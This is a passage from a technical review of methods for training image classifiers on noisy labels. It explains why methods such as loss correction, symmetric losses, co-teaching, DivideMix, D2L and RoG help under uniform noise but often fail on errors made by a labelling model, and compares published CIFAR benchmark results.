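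This works if such perfect examples exist and if the network models the noisy-label probabilities accurately. The second condition is harder to justify, and estimating the matrix was the bottleneck in the experiments. Gold loss correction (GLC), a later variant, estimates the matrix from a small set of trusted labels.

Both corrections fail on a labelling model's errors, even with the correct matrix. Suppose a model's errors match the table above, and it labels a curled-up tabby "dog" every time. The forward loss for the tabby is −log(0.3 f_cat + f_dog), which is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 1. For a cat that the model always labels correctly, the backward loss 1.43ℓ_cat − 0.43ℓ_dog falls without limit as the probability of "dog" approaches zero. Under class-conditional noise, the occasional "dog" label on similar cats would prevent this.

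Estimating the matrix doesn't help either. The row for cats is estimated from a perfect example of a cat, which will be a very clear picture that the labelling model almost certainly labels correctly. The estimated row will then be close to (0, 1, 0), and the correction will have almost no effect. Patrini and colleagues call class-conditional noise an approximation, which they think is useful for classes such as dog breeds that non-experts may confuse whatever the picture. Open-set noise also breaks the assumption, because an outlier's true class has no row in the matrix.

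### Losses that add up to a constant

Symmetric losses need neither a matrix nor the noise rate. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if, for every input and every possible prediction, its values for the K labels add up to the same constant:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C.

Take an input x of true class y under uniform noise with rate r. It keeps its label with probability 1 − r and gets each wrong label with probability r/(K − 1), so its average loss is

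(1 − r) · L(f(x), y) + r/(K − 1) · [sum of L(f(x), k) over all k ≠ y].

Because the K losses add up to C, the sum in brackets equals C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(1 − rK/(K − 1)) · L(f(x), y) + rC/(K − 1).

The risk of a classifier is its average loss over all inputs. Averaging the last expression therefore gives

noisy risk = (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · clean risk + rC/(K − 1).

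The last term is the same for every classifier, and the multiplier is positive when r < (K − 1)/K, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. Uniform noise shrinks the gaps between class probabilities by the same multiplier.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels depends on the network's output. With three classes, the sum is 3.3 if the network gives each class a probability of 1/3, but 4.0 if it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For label k, this equals 2 − 2f_k(x), where f_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k. The sum over all K labels is therefore always 2K − 2, which is 4 for three classes.

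The derivation fails for semantic noise at the step that replaces the sum in brackets, which requires every wrong label to appear with equal weight. A labelling model g gives x a single label, so the average loss at x is L(f(x), g(x)), and the constant C never appears. The noisy risk is the average of this loss over x, and the classifier that minimises it reproduces g's labels, including the wrong ones.

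Ghosh and colleagues proved weaker results for noise between these extremes. If the noise rate varies by input but the wrong labels are still evenly spread, the guarantee holds when some classifier reaches zero clean risk and the rate stays below (K − 1)/K for every input. For class-conditional noise, the guarantee also requires that each wrong label is less likely than the right one and that no individual loss exceeds C/(K − 1), a bound MAE satisfies. A labelling model's errors meet neither set of conditions.

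Open-set noise can be harmless to a symmetric loss, which is one whose sum over all K classes is a constant C. If an outlier's label is equally likely to be any of the K classes, its average loss is C/K whatever the network predicts, so outliers do not change which classifier is best. Replacing random training images with outside images and keeping the old labels nearly meets this condition. Collecting images by web search does not, because a zoo map returned for "cat" is always labelled "cat".

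These guarantees describe an ideal minimum, and some symmetric losses train poorly. According to *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023), researchers therefore combine losses that underfit (learn too little from the data) with cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) interpolates between cross-entropy and MAE, and symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) averages cross-entropy with a loss equivalent to MAE. Despite its name, SCE is not symmetric in the sense above, because the cross-entropy part has no constant sum. Dividing any positive loss by its sum over all labels does make it symmetric, because the values then add up to 1. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* gives a general way to turn other losses into symmetric ones, but the guarantee still covers only uniform noise and some kinds of non-uniform noise.

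### Mixing labels with the network's own predictions

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, train on a blend of the given label and the network's current answer. In the soft version, the target for class k is

β · t_k + (1 − β) · f_k(x),

where t_k is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. The hard version gives the whole share 1 − β to the class that the network currently finds most probable. Suppose a cat is labelled "truck", the network thinks it is a cat, and β is 0.8. The hard target is then 0.8 "truck" and 0.2 "cat", which weakens the pull towards the wrong answer. As the network improves, its answers become better targets, and these improve it further.

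Bootstrapping, proposed by Reed and colleagues, assumes that a wrong label will be inconsistent with other inputs that the network assigns to the same class, as when a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". They also warn that a learner that distrusts its labels too much may become "delusional". At high rates of uniform noise, the network's predictions may dominate training before they are good enough.

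Blending each label with the network's own prediction often doesn't correct a labelling model's errors, because the network learns the same errors. If the model has labelled most curled-up brown cats "dog", a network trained on its labels will tend to predict "dog" for them too, in which case the label and the prediction are both wrong. Blending helps only with the cats that the network classifies correctly despite their labels. It can't produce a correct target for an outlier, because the label and the prediction both come from the list of known classes.

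### Keeping the examples with low loss

Selection methods try to leave wrong labels out of training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks side by side on small batches of examples. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network updates itself on that selection. The share of each batch that they keep in epoch t (the t-th pass through the data) is

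R(t) = 1 − r · min(t/10, 1).

At a 40% noise rate, the networks keep 96% of each batch in the first epoch, 80% in the fifth and 60% from the tenth on. The share shrinks before the networks start memorising wrong labels.

Each network trains on the examples the other selects, so that one can correct the other's mistakes. If a network trained on its own selection, a wrong label that it let through once would become easier to fit and would be let through again. Of two earlier methods, MentorNet uses an extra network to choose examples for the main one or, without clean validation data, selects low-loss examples on a preset schedule. Decoupling also trains two networks, but updates them only on examples where their predictions differ. Han and colleagues object that wrong labels are spread over all the examples, so many of the examples where the networks disagree are also mislabeled.

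Small-loss selection assumes that wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones. Co-teaching also needs the noise rate, which can be estimated from validation data. *Step-E* (2025) sorts examples by loss in each epoch and drops those with the highest loss. Its analysis makes the assumption explicit by showing that selection recovers the clean examples if the loss distributions of clean and mislabelled examples are separated.

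How well the distributions separate depends on the kind of noise. With five classes, 50% uniform noise leaves the correct label 37.5 percentage points ahead of each wrong one, while flipping 45% of labels to a single wrong class leaves it only 10 points ahead of that class. Han and colleagues consider the second case much harder, although its noise rate is lower. Semantic errors remove even this lead for the pictures they affect. If the labelling model's mistakes were as easy to fit as its correct labels, the selected 60% would contain the same proportion of wrong labels as the full dataset. Exchanging selections would not help, because both networks learn from the same labels and are likely to pick up the same mistakes.

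Selection suits outliers better, because they should be discarded. It works if their labels are hard for the network to fit, which is more likely when those labels are unrelated to the pictures.

### Mixture models on the loss

Dropping examples wastes good pictures with bad labels. *DivideMix* keeps the pictures and discards the labels. It first trains two networks normally for a few epochs, and then repeats the following in each epoch:

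1. Compute each example's loss, and fit the losses with a mixture of two bell curves (Gaussian distributions). The curve with the lower mean represents correct labels.
2. Give each example a probability w of belonging to that curve. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled.
3. Hand this division to the other network, which trains on both sets.
4. For labelled examples, use w · label + (1 − w) · prediction as the target. For unlabelled ones, use the average prediction of the two networks.

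In both cases the method sharpens the target, which raises the probability of its leading class. If a picture is labelled "dog" with w = 0.7 and the network assigns probability 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the target in step 4 is 0.73 "dog" and 0.27 "cat". Sharpening changes it to 0.88 "dog" and 0.12 "cat", so a mislabelled picture that enters the labelled set mostly keeps its wrong label.

DivideMix divides the data only once per epoch, so the effects of misplaced examples build up until the next division. *SemiNLL* (2020) divides each small batch instead.

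DivideMix assumes that the losses form two groups, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels, and that its networks can guess the true classes of the examples whose labels they discard. The DivideMix paper reports that the first assumption failed on class-conditional noise. During initial training, the network quickly fitted the wrong labels and became overconfident, so most losses were close to zero and the mixture model could not separate them. The method therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions, which spreads the losses out again.

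The same problem should be worse with semantic noise, because the wrong labels depend on how the images look and are easier to learn. A penalty on confidence spreads out the losses, but it can't give a high loss to a wrong label that the network learns easily. With open-set noise, the first assumption may hold while the second fails, because step 4 gives a chair a made-up label from the known classes. Newer selection methods, such as the one in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), therefore put outliers in a third group.

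### Dimension as a warning sign

The methods so far use what the network predicts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, look at its hidden features, the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer computes for each picture. Their method, D2L, tracks how many dimensions the features occupy around each example. In a flat plane, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in three-dimensional space eight times as many, so the growth in neighbours reveals the dimension. With r_i the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours and r_max the largest of these distances, the estimate is

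local dimension = −1 / [average of log(r_i/r_max) over the k neighbours].

On clean labels, the average dimension fell during training and then levelled off. With 40% uniform noise it fell and then rose again, at about the time when test accuracy began to drop. D2L treats the rise as a sign of memorisation. When the dimension exceeds its average over the preceding epochs by two standard deviations, the method restores the network from the epoch before and, from then on, trains on the target

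α · label + (1 − α) · prediction, with α = exp(−(t/t_max) · d_t/d_min).

Here t is the current epoch, t_max is the total number of epochs, d_t is the current dimension and d_min is the lowest so far. Halfway through training, with the dimension 20% above its minimum, α is 0.55. The method is a form of bootstrapping in which the dimension helps set how much weight the labels get, and α is the same for every training example.

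Ma and colleagues explain the rise in dimension by how a mislabelled picture's features move during training. If a cat is labelled "truck", training pushes its features away from the other cats and towards the trucks, where it is an outlier because its pixels are still those of a cat. The space around it stretches to accommodate it, which raises the local dimension. A cat that a labelling model has mistaken for a dog moves less. It probably already lies near the dogs, among other cats with the same wrong label, and the network may fit them all without stretching the space. The rise in dimension that D2L uses as a warning then comes late or not at all, and the predictions D2L would substitute for the labels contain the same errors.

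Ma and colleagues tested D2L only on uniform noise and left the effect of asymmetric noise as an open question. Lee and colleagues later found that D2L did worse than training that ignored the noise on all six of their machine-labelled datasets. With outliers, D2L may still detect when the network starts to fit the noise, but it can't correct their labels because none of the available classes is right.

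### A Gaussian classifier on hidden features

Lee and colleagues designed their semantic noise to test their own method, the robust generative classifier (RoG), which replaces only the last step of a trained network. RoG models the hidden features of each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and a spread (covariance) that all classes share. It then assigns a new picture to a class according to how probable the picture's features are under each distribution.

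Wrong labels would distort the centres and the spread, so Lee and colleagues estimate both from the most tightly clustered half, approximately, of the examples carrying each label. Finding that half exactly is computationally intractable, so they approximate it. They start with a random half, compute its centre and spread, keep the half of the examples closest to that centre (measured relative to the spread), and repeat. Statisticians have long used this estimator, called the minimum covariance determinant. A single extreme point can shift an ordinary average by any amount, whereas this estimator withstands extreme values in nearly half of the data.

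Their theorem concerns training sets that grow without limit, and it makes these assumptions:

- Correctly labelled examples of a class scatter around the class centre with the same variance σ² in every direction.
- Mislabelled examples scatter around a centre of their own with variance σ_out², which is larger than σ².
- All classes have equal numbers of examples and equal shares of mislabelled ones.
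- The selected fraction and the mislabelled fraction add up to less than 1. Since RoG selects about half, fewer than half of the labels may be wrong.

Under these conditions, the robust centres converge to the true ones, while the error of the ordinary averages stays proportional to the share of wrong labels. As a result, RoG has a better bound on its classification error.

Uniform noise with a rate below 50% fits this assumption well. The pictures wrongly labelled "dog" come from all nine other classes, so their features are scattered. When a model does the labelling, the pictures wrongly labelled "dog" are mostly cats, specifically those that look most like dogs. Their features form a compact group next to those of the real dogs, so the tightest half of the "dog" examples can include many of them, which pulls the estimated centre towards the cats. RoG's gains were indeed mostly smaller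 on machine-made labels.

The RoG paper describes most of the theorem's assumptions as unnecessary for RoG to be the better classifier, and leaves relaxing them to future work. RoG also needs hidden features that separate the true classes, and a network that has learned the labelling model's mistakes is less certain to have them. Outliers satisfy the scatter condition if they come from many different sources, but less well if they all look alike.

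### Blending pairs of examples

Mixup changes the training data without trying to find the errors in it. For each pair of examples it draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and trains on the blend

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with target λ · label₁ + (1 − λ) · label₂.

Blending a cat image and a truck image with λ = 0.7 weights their pixels 0.7 and 0.3 and gives the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck". Training on such blends encourages the network to change its predictions gradually between examples. It also makes any one label harder to memorise, because each image keeps appearing in new blends with new targets. DivideMix uses a version that always gives the larger weight to the first example, so the blend stays closer to it.

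Mixup needs no noise rate, transition matrix or separation between clean and noisy losses, so it makes few assumptions that a particular kind of noise could violate. But it also corrects little. If a labelling model has labelled two similar cats "dog", their blend is another cat labelled "dog". Mixup's resistance to memorisation helps with scattered errors, which a network would have to learn one by one. It helps much less with errors that form a pattern, or with outliers, which mixup blends into the training data with their labels attached.

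### Modelling how difficult each example is

Difficult examples with correct labels can also have a high loss, so several recent methods try to distinguish them from mislabelled ones. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) describes the same problem with a common difficulty score, the size of the network's prediction error during training, and argues that selection also needs geometric information about the data.

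*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IDO, which replaces the loss with a count of "wrong events", the epochs in which the network's prediction for an example differed from its given label. The loss of a mislabelled example drops towards zero once the network has memorised it, but its count of wrong events remains. Clear pictures collect few wrong events if labelled correctly and many if mislabelled. Pictures near the border between two classes end up in the middle because the network's prediction keeps changing.

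For each class, IDO fits the counts with a mixture of two beta distributions. Unlike bell curves, these can pile up at the ends of the range, as the counts do. The mixture gives every example a probability c of being correctly labelled, and a difficulty score

difficulty = c · F₁ + (1 − c) · (1 − F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the clean and the noisy distribution that lie below the example's count. The score is near 0 at both ends of the range and near 1 in the middle. IDO then weights three training goals separately for each example. It learns the given label with weight c and the network's own prediction with weight 1 − c. The difficulty score sets the weight of a third goal, which is to give the same answer for two altered versions of the picture.

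IDO removes the fixed thresholds of earlier methods and treats hard examples more carefully, but it still takes disagreement between the network's prediction and the label as evidence of an error. If a network learns early on to classify the tabby as a dog, matching its wrong label, the tabby will have almost no wrong events. IDO then treats it as clean and easy and gives the wrong label nearly full weight. An outlier may have many wrong events, but its replacement label is still a known class.

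### The assumptions side by side

The entries below show whether each method's assumption holds, not how accurate the method is. "Mostly" means that the assumption holds early in training but less well as the network memorises.

| Family | What it assumes | Uniform noise | Semantic noise | Open-set noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward correction | The wrong label depends only on the true class, through a known or estimable T | Yes, if r < (K − 1)/K | No | No, outliers have no row in T |
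| Symmetric losses | Wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes | Yes, if r < (K − 1)/K | No | Only if outliers' labels are evenly random |
| Bootstrapping and relabelling | The network's predictions contradict wrong labels and are right | Mostly | Seldom | No, every prediction is wrong |
| Small-loss selection, co-teaching | Wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones | Mostly | Seldom | If outliers' labels are hard to fit |
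| DivideMix | Losses form two groups, and the networks can guess the discarded labels | Mostly | Seldom | The first part may hold, the second fails |
| D2L | Fitting wrong labels raises the dimension of the features, and predictions can replace labels | Mostly | Seldom | The first part may hold, the second fails |
| RoG | Mislabelled examples are widely scattered and fewer than about half | Yes, if r is below about 50% | No, they cluster near the wrong class | If the outliers are varied |
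| Mixup | Almost nothing, but it helps most when errors follow no pattern | Yes | No pattern-free errors to resist | If outliers' labels follow no pattern |
| IDO | The network disagrees with wrong labels in most epochs, and its predictions can replace them | Mostly | Seldom | The first part may hold, the second fails |

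## Do methods that win under uniform noise also win under semantic noise?

Methods that win under uniform noise do not reliably win under semantic noise. Those that add ten or twenty points of accuracy under uniform noise tend to add only a few points, or none, when a trained model produced the labels, and some do worse than ordinary training. Whether the ranking of methods also changes depends on the benchmark. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the best method under uniform noise is the worst under semantic noise, while in Gu and colleagues' experiments, one method is often the best under both.

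### Six methods, two kinds of noise

Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. To create semantic noise, they labelled images with three standard networks (a DenseNet, a ResNet and a VGG network) trained on 5% of CIFAR-10 or 20% of CIFAR-100. This gave six machine-labelled datasets, with noise rates of 32%, 38% and 34% on CIFAR-10 and 34%, 37% and 37% on CIFAR-100.

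On each of these six datasets, they trained a new DenseNet with each of six methods: ordinary cross-entropy, hard bootstrapping, soft bootstrapping, forward correction, backward correction, and D2L, which checks the network's features for signs of memorisation. They tested each network with its usual final layer and again with that layer replaced by RoG, the Gaussian classifier. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and with the ResNet's labels, 38% of which are wrong.

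| Training method | Uniform, 40% | With RoG | ResNet's labels, 38% | With RoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.8 | 74.7 | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Hard bootstrapping | 76.0 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 65.2 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Forward correction | 78.0 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Backward correction | 62.8 | 68.3 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| D2L | 86.7 | 87.0 | 59.1 | 60.3 |

Without RoG, the methods are 24 points apart under uniform noise. On the ResNet's labels, every method except D2L scores between 62.0 and 62.4, and D2L is about three points lower. The other five semantic datasets look much the same, and the largest gain over cross-entropy on any of them was 0.6 points. The results are single figures with no margin of error, so the order of methods this close together probably means nothing.

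Under uniform noise, D2L led on CIFAR-10 at 20%, 40% and 60%, and on photographs of house numbers with 60% noise it scored 92.9% against 38.3% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with semantic noise it scored 5.0%, 23.7% and 41.0%, depending on the labelling model, while cross-entropy stayed near 51%. Some of that gap may come from D2L being unstable with 100 classes, because it also scored only 9.5% on CIFAR-100 under 60% uniform noise, against 35.0% for cross-entropy. Under both kinds of noise, the damage on CIFAR-100 was partly in the last layer. Applying RoG to the network that scored 5.0% raised its accuracy to 31.7%, so its hidden features still held information about the classes.

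RoG's gain also shrinks under semantic noise. With cross-entropy training, it added 10.9 points on CIFAR-10 under 40% uniform noise, but only 1.1 to 1.9 points on the three semantic versions. On CIFAR-100, it added 10.8 points under 40% uniform noise and about 2.5 on the labels from the ResNet and the VGG network. The DenseNet's labels are an exception, with a gain of 10.4 points to 61.1%. That accuracy is more than six points above every other RoG result on the same labels, so it may be a misprint.

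Lee and colleagues compared selection methods under uniform noise and under flips to a single class, using a nine-layer network, but did not test them on semantic noise. On CIFAR-100, co-teaching raised accuracy from 25.2% to 41.5% under 50% uniform noise, but only from 32.0% to 33.3% under 45% flips. MentorNet gained 13.8 points under the uniform noise and lost 0.4 under the flips. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching helped almost as much under flips (22 points) as under uniform noise (25 points). The two text datasets had only uniform noise. RoG helped on them at every noise rate, whereas GLC, which estimates the transition matrix from trusted labels, fell 13 points below ordinary training on Twitter data at 20% noise.

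### The student and its labelling model

The methods probably score similarly on semantic noise because none of them can get far above the labelling model's accuracy. The next table compares each labelling model's accuracy (100% minus its error rate) with the test accuracy of the DenseNet student trained on its labels.

| Dataset | Labelling model | Its accuracy | Student, cross-entropy | Student, D2L |
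|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 68 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 62 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 66 | 68.8 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 66 | 50.7 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 63 | 50.7 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 63 | 51.1 | 41.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the student trained with cross-entropy roughly matches the accuracy of its labelling model. We would expect this from the theory, since the relative signal strength is zero at every picture the labelling model gets wrong. But equal accuracy does not prove that the student makes the same mistakes, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the two models agree. The student trained on the VGG network's labels must have corrected some errors, because its accuracy was almost three points higher than the network's.

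Research on weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and studies when the stronger model corrects the weaker one's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory, according to which the stronger model can surpass the weaker one but inherits its systematic mistakes unless the layout of the data allows them to be corrected.

CIFAR-100 does not fit the pattern, since its students finish 12 to 15 points below their labelling models. This is probably because a student with 100 classes and about 400 images of each makes many mistakes of its own besides those it inherits from its labels. With clean labels, the same DenseNet reaches 94.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 75.7% on CIFAR-100. If the two kinds of error were independent, a student that is right 75.7% of the time, learning from labels that are right 66% of the time, would score 50%. This is a crude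 estimate, but the measured figure was 50.7%.

### One network across all the kinds of noise

The first table in this section is safe to read down its columns but not across them. Its uniform results come from a ResNet with 44 layers and its semantic results from a DenseNet with 100, and the noise rates are 40% and 38%. Read across, cross-entropy seems to lose almost nothing by the change from uniform to semantic noise (63.8% against 62.3%). But under the same 40% uniform noise the DenseNet scores 72.3%, so the choice of network alone is worth 8.5 points. Lee and colleagues also trained the DenseNet with cross-entropy on every kind of noise they studied, which allows a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10:

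| Noise | Rate | Cross-entropy | With RoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Uniform | 20% | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| Uniform | 40% | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| Uniform | 60% | 55.4 | 75.5 |
| Flips to one class | 20% | 79.2 | 91.2 |
| Flips to one class | 40% | 56.3 | 86.4 |
| Semantic, DenseNet's labels | 32% | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Semantic, VGG's labels | 34% | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| Semantic, ResNet's labels | 38% | 62.3 | 64.2 |
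| Open-set, CIFAR-100 images | 60% | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Open-set, ImageNet images | 60% | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Open-set, both sources | 60% | 81.6 | 84.4 |

Interpolating between the uniform-noise results at 20% and 40% gives accuracies of 73% to 76% for noise rates of 32% to 38%, and the semantic-noise results are 6 to 11 points lower. On CIFAR-100, by the same calculation, accuracy under semantic noise is only one to three points lower than under uniform noise, even though the students there trained on a fifth fewer images. Open-set noise at a rate of 60% lowered the network's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 39 for uniform noise.

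RoG helps most with flips, where it adds 30 points at the 40% rate, probably because flips mislabel ordinary members of a class. Ordinary cats labelled "dog" have features in the cat cluster, far from the dogs, so RoG can exclude them more easily than cats that a labelling model mistakes for dogs. However, the gain depends heavily on the network, and with a ResNet under the same flips it was only 3.4 points. Under 60% uniform noise, RoG adds 20 points in three steps of similar size. A plain Gaussian classifier on the last hidden layer scores 60.1%, estimating its parameters robustly raises that to 67.7%, and combining classifiers from several layers raises it to 75.5%.

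The paper has no results for forward correction or D2L on the DenseNet under uniform noise, so the network could explain part of the change in ranking. It is less likely to explain why every method's gain nearly disappeared, since the DenseNet had plenty of room to improve under uniform noise.

### A pool of raters instead of one labelling model

Gu and colleagues avoided the differences in networks and noise rates. For each dataset labelled by a pool of 10 to 20 models, which they call "raters", they built a second one with uniform noise at the same rate, then trained a ResNet-50 on both.

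They first checked whether their labels resemble human ones. They had about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only about 4.8% of these were wrong, so they increased the share of wrong human labels to match the share in each pool. To measure the distance between two datasets, they took half the summed absolute difference between each image's two label distributions and averaged it over images. The distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for labels that never overlap. At the lowest noise level, the distance from the human labels was 0.207 for uniform noise, 0.196 for class-conditional noise and 0.180 for the raters' labels. At the highest, the distances were 0.787, 0.766 and 0.742. The raters' labels were closer at every level, but only by 6% to 13% compared with uniform noise.

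The main experiment compared five training methods on four tasks. The methods were cross-entropy, bootstrapping, co-teaching, MCSoftMax (cross-entropy with label uncertainty that depends on the input) and MentorMix (MentorNet's selection combined with mixup). Two of the tasks, cats against dogs and PatchCamelyon (lymph node scans), have only two classes. The table shows three of the methods at the highest noise level for each task. Each cell gives accuracy on the raters' labels, then accuracy under uniform noise at the same rate.

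| Task | Noise rate | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 46.7 / 29.9 | 49.2 / 39.2 | 50.0 / 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 60.1 / 61.9 | 63.4 / 66.1 | 69.4 / 78.9 |
| Cats vs dogs | 29% | 82.0 / 82.7 | 84.0 / 86.7 | 84.8 / 89.6 |
| PatchCamelyon | 23% | 75.7 / 81.6 | 77.5 / 80.9 | 73.6 / 79.7 |

The raters' mistakes do less harm than uniform noise when there are 100 classes, but generally more when there are two. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the result depended on the method. At 11% and 19% noise, cross-entropy did about five points better with the raters' labels than with uniform noise, while co-teaching and MentorMix did better with uniform noise.

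The best method is often the same under uniform and semantic noise. MentorMix led under both on CIFAR-100 at all three noise levels and on CIFAR-10 at the two higher ones. Its margin over cross-entropy was smaller under semantic noise, though. On CIFAR-100 at 38% noise, it gained 19.5 points with uniform noise and 5.3 with the raters' labels, which contain semantic noise. Some other methods changed rank. On CIFAR-10 at 48% noise, MCSoftMax was below cross-entropy under uniform noise but five points above it on the raters' labels, where it also overtook co-teaching. On PatchCamelyon at 23% noise, MCSoftMax was the best method under uniform noise and the worst on the raters' labels, though its results there varied widely from run to run.

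Gu and colleagues also tried forward correction and RoG, and neither improved significantly on cross-entropy for the raters' labels. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, none of the methods they tried did.

### Why the number of classes matters

Gu and colleagues explain the pattern by where the errors fall. In a two-class task, raters mislabel pictures near the decision boundary, which corrupts the information a classifier needs most. With 100 classes, raters confuse one mammal with another but rarely with a vehicle, so their errors damage only the boundaries between similar classes.

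The first half of this seems to conflict with Oyen and colleagues' finding about errors near a boundary, but the points near their boundaries were truly ambiguous. A network trained on clean labels tells cats from dogs with 97.8% accuracy, so most of the pictures mislabeled by a pool of raters with a 29% error rate have a clear answer.

The number of images per class probably matters as well. Uniform noise does harm mainly by reducing the amount of useful data, and CIFAR-100 has few images per class. The raters' training used up about half of the dataset, which leaves the student about 250 images per class. At 43% uniform noise, about 140 of those have correct labels. The two-class tasks have thousands of images per class, so a network can average out uniform noise, but not a labelling model's mistakes. This would also explain why Lee and colleagues' semantic noise was clearly worse than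 uniform noise on CIFAR-10 but only slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

### What could reconcile the two papers

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' cross-entropy network did 6 to 11 points worse on semantic noise than on uniform noise, whereas Gu and colleagues' network did better on semantic noise at low noise rates and nearly as well at 48%. Neither paper tests why, so the explanations here are inferences.

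The most important difference is probably the number of labelling models. When raters disagree about a picture, some of the labels on similar pictures are still correct, and a student can learn from those. The students' scores support this. On CIFAR-10 at 48% noise, the average rater is right 52% of the time and the cross-entropy student scores 60.1%. On cats against dogs at 29% noise, the average rater is right 71% of the time and the student scores 82.0%. Averaging over raters lets these students beat the average rater by 8 to 11 points, whereas Lee and colleagues' students beat their single labelling model by at most three. The advantage disappears on CIFAR-10 at lower noise, when the average rater is right 89% of the time and the student scores 83.6%.

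The models that produced the labels also differ in quality. Lee and colleagues trained their labelling models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, while the raters were trained on roughly ten times as many. At an error rate of 11%, the raters' mistakes are more likely to fall on pictures that are hard for any model, which a student might have misclassified anyway.

Finally, the choice of training settings may bias the scores. Lee and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, while Gu and colleagues tuned their settings on validation images that the raters had also labelled. A network scores higher on such images when it copies the raters' mistakes, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their choice of settings.

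### Errors aimed at the ambiguous pictures

Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, held the network and the noise rate fixed and varied only the kind of noise. To make what they call feature-dependent noise, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Train a network on the clean dataset, and soften its output probabilities so that the less likely classes stand out.
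2. Train a second network of the same size on a mixture of those soft outputs and the true labels, which spreads the images of each class more widely in feature space.
3. Find the images to which the second network gives a high probability of belonging to another class, and relabel them as that class.

This is close to semantic noise, but it places errors only on the pictures that the model finds most ambiguous, and the researcher can set the rate. They also tested "locally concentrated" noise, which randomly relabels whole clusters of similar images. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-100 with 35% noise, in per cent:

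| Noise | Ordinary | Forward | Bootstrapping | D2L | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 52 | 59 | 57 | 59 | 57 |
| Class-conditional | 52 | 54 | 51 | 54 | 57 |
| Locally concentrated | 31 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 57 |
| Feature-dependent | 38 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 55 |

D2L again drops from joint first to last, this time with no change of network, so the network change in Lee and colleagues' tests is less likely to explain its result there. Forward correction's gain fell from seven points to three even though it used the true transition matrix here.

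Co-teaching gains 17 points under feature-dependent noise, the opposite of what the theory suggests, but only 1.3 to 2.5 points on the raters' labels for CIFAR-100. The difference may come from how Algan and Ulusoy place the wrong labels. If they are all on ambiguous pictures, discarding the 35% of pictures that are hardest to fit removes many of those labels, along with some difficult pictures whose labels are correct.

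They also varied the amount of training data, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at 35% noise. Using the whole training set instead of 10% of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, but under feature-dependent noise accuracy went from 77% to 76%. This is what one would expect if feature-dependent errors remove the signal for some pictures instead of weakening it for all of them.

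Accuracy on noisy validation labels ranked two networks in the wrong order. On the same dataset at 35% noise, the network trained with feature-dependent noise scored 83% on validation images with the same kind of errors and 76% on the clean test set. The network trained with uniform noise scored 58% on validation and 89% on the test set.

### Newer methods and newer benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed IDO, compared ten methods on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained ResNet-50. At 40% noise, the symmetric cross-entropy loss (SCE) beat ordinary training by 9.9 points under uniform noise but did 1.6 points worse than it under instance-dependent noise. The strongest methods scored about the same under both, four of them between 82% and 84%. The instance-dependent noise came from a formula that computes flip probabilities from each image's features, so it is a milder test than a labelling model's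 mistakes. Flips between similar classes changed the ranking more, and DivideMix fell from third under uniform noise (83.1%) to ninth (66.6%).

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found more agreement between kinds of noise. It tested ten methods on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, with uniform and instance-dependent noise at 20%, 50% and 90%, and mostly the same families of methods did best under both. At 50% noise, co-teaching and the methods that reuse suspect images without their labels mostly stayed accurate, while transition-matrix methods and robust losses did worse.

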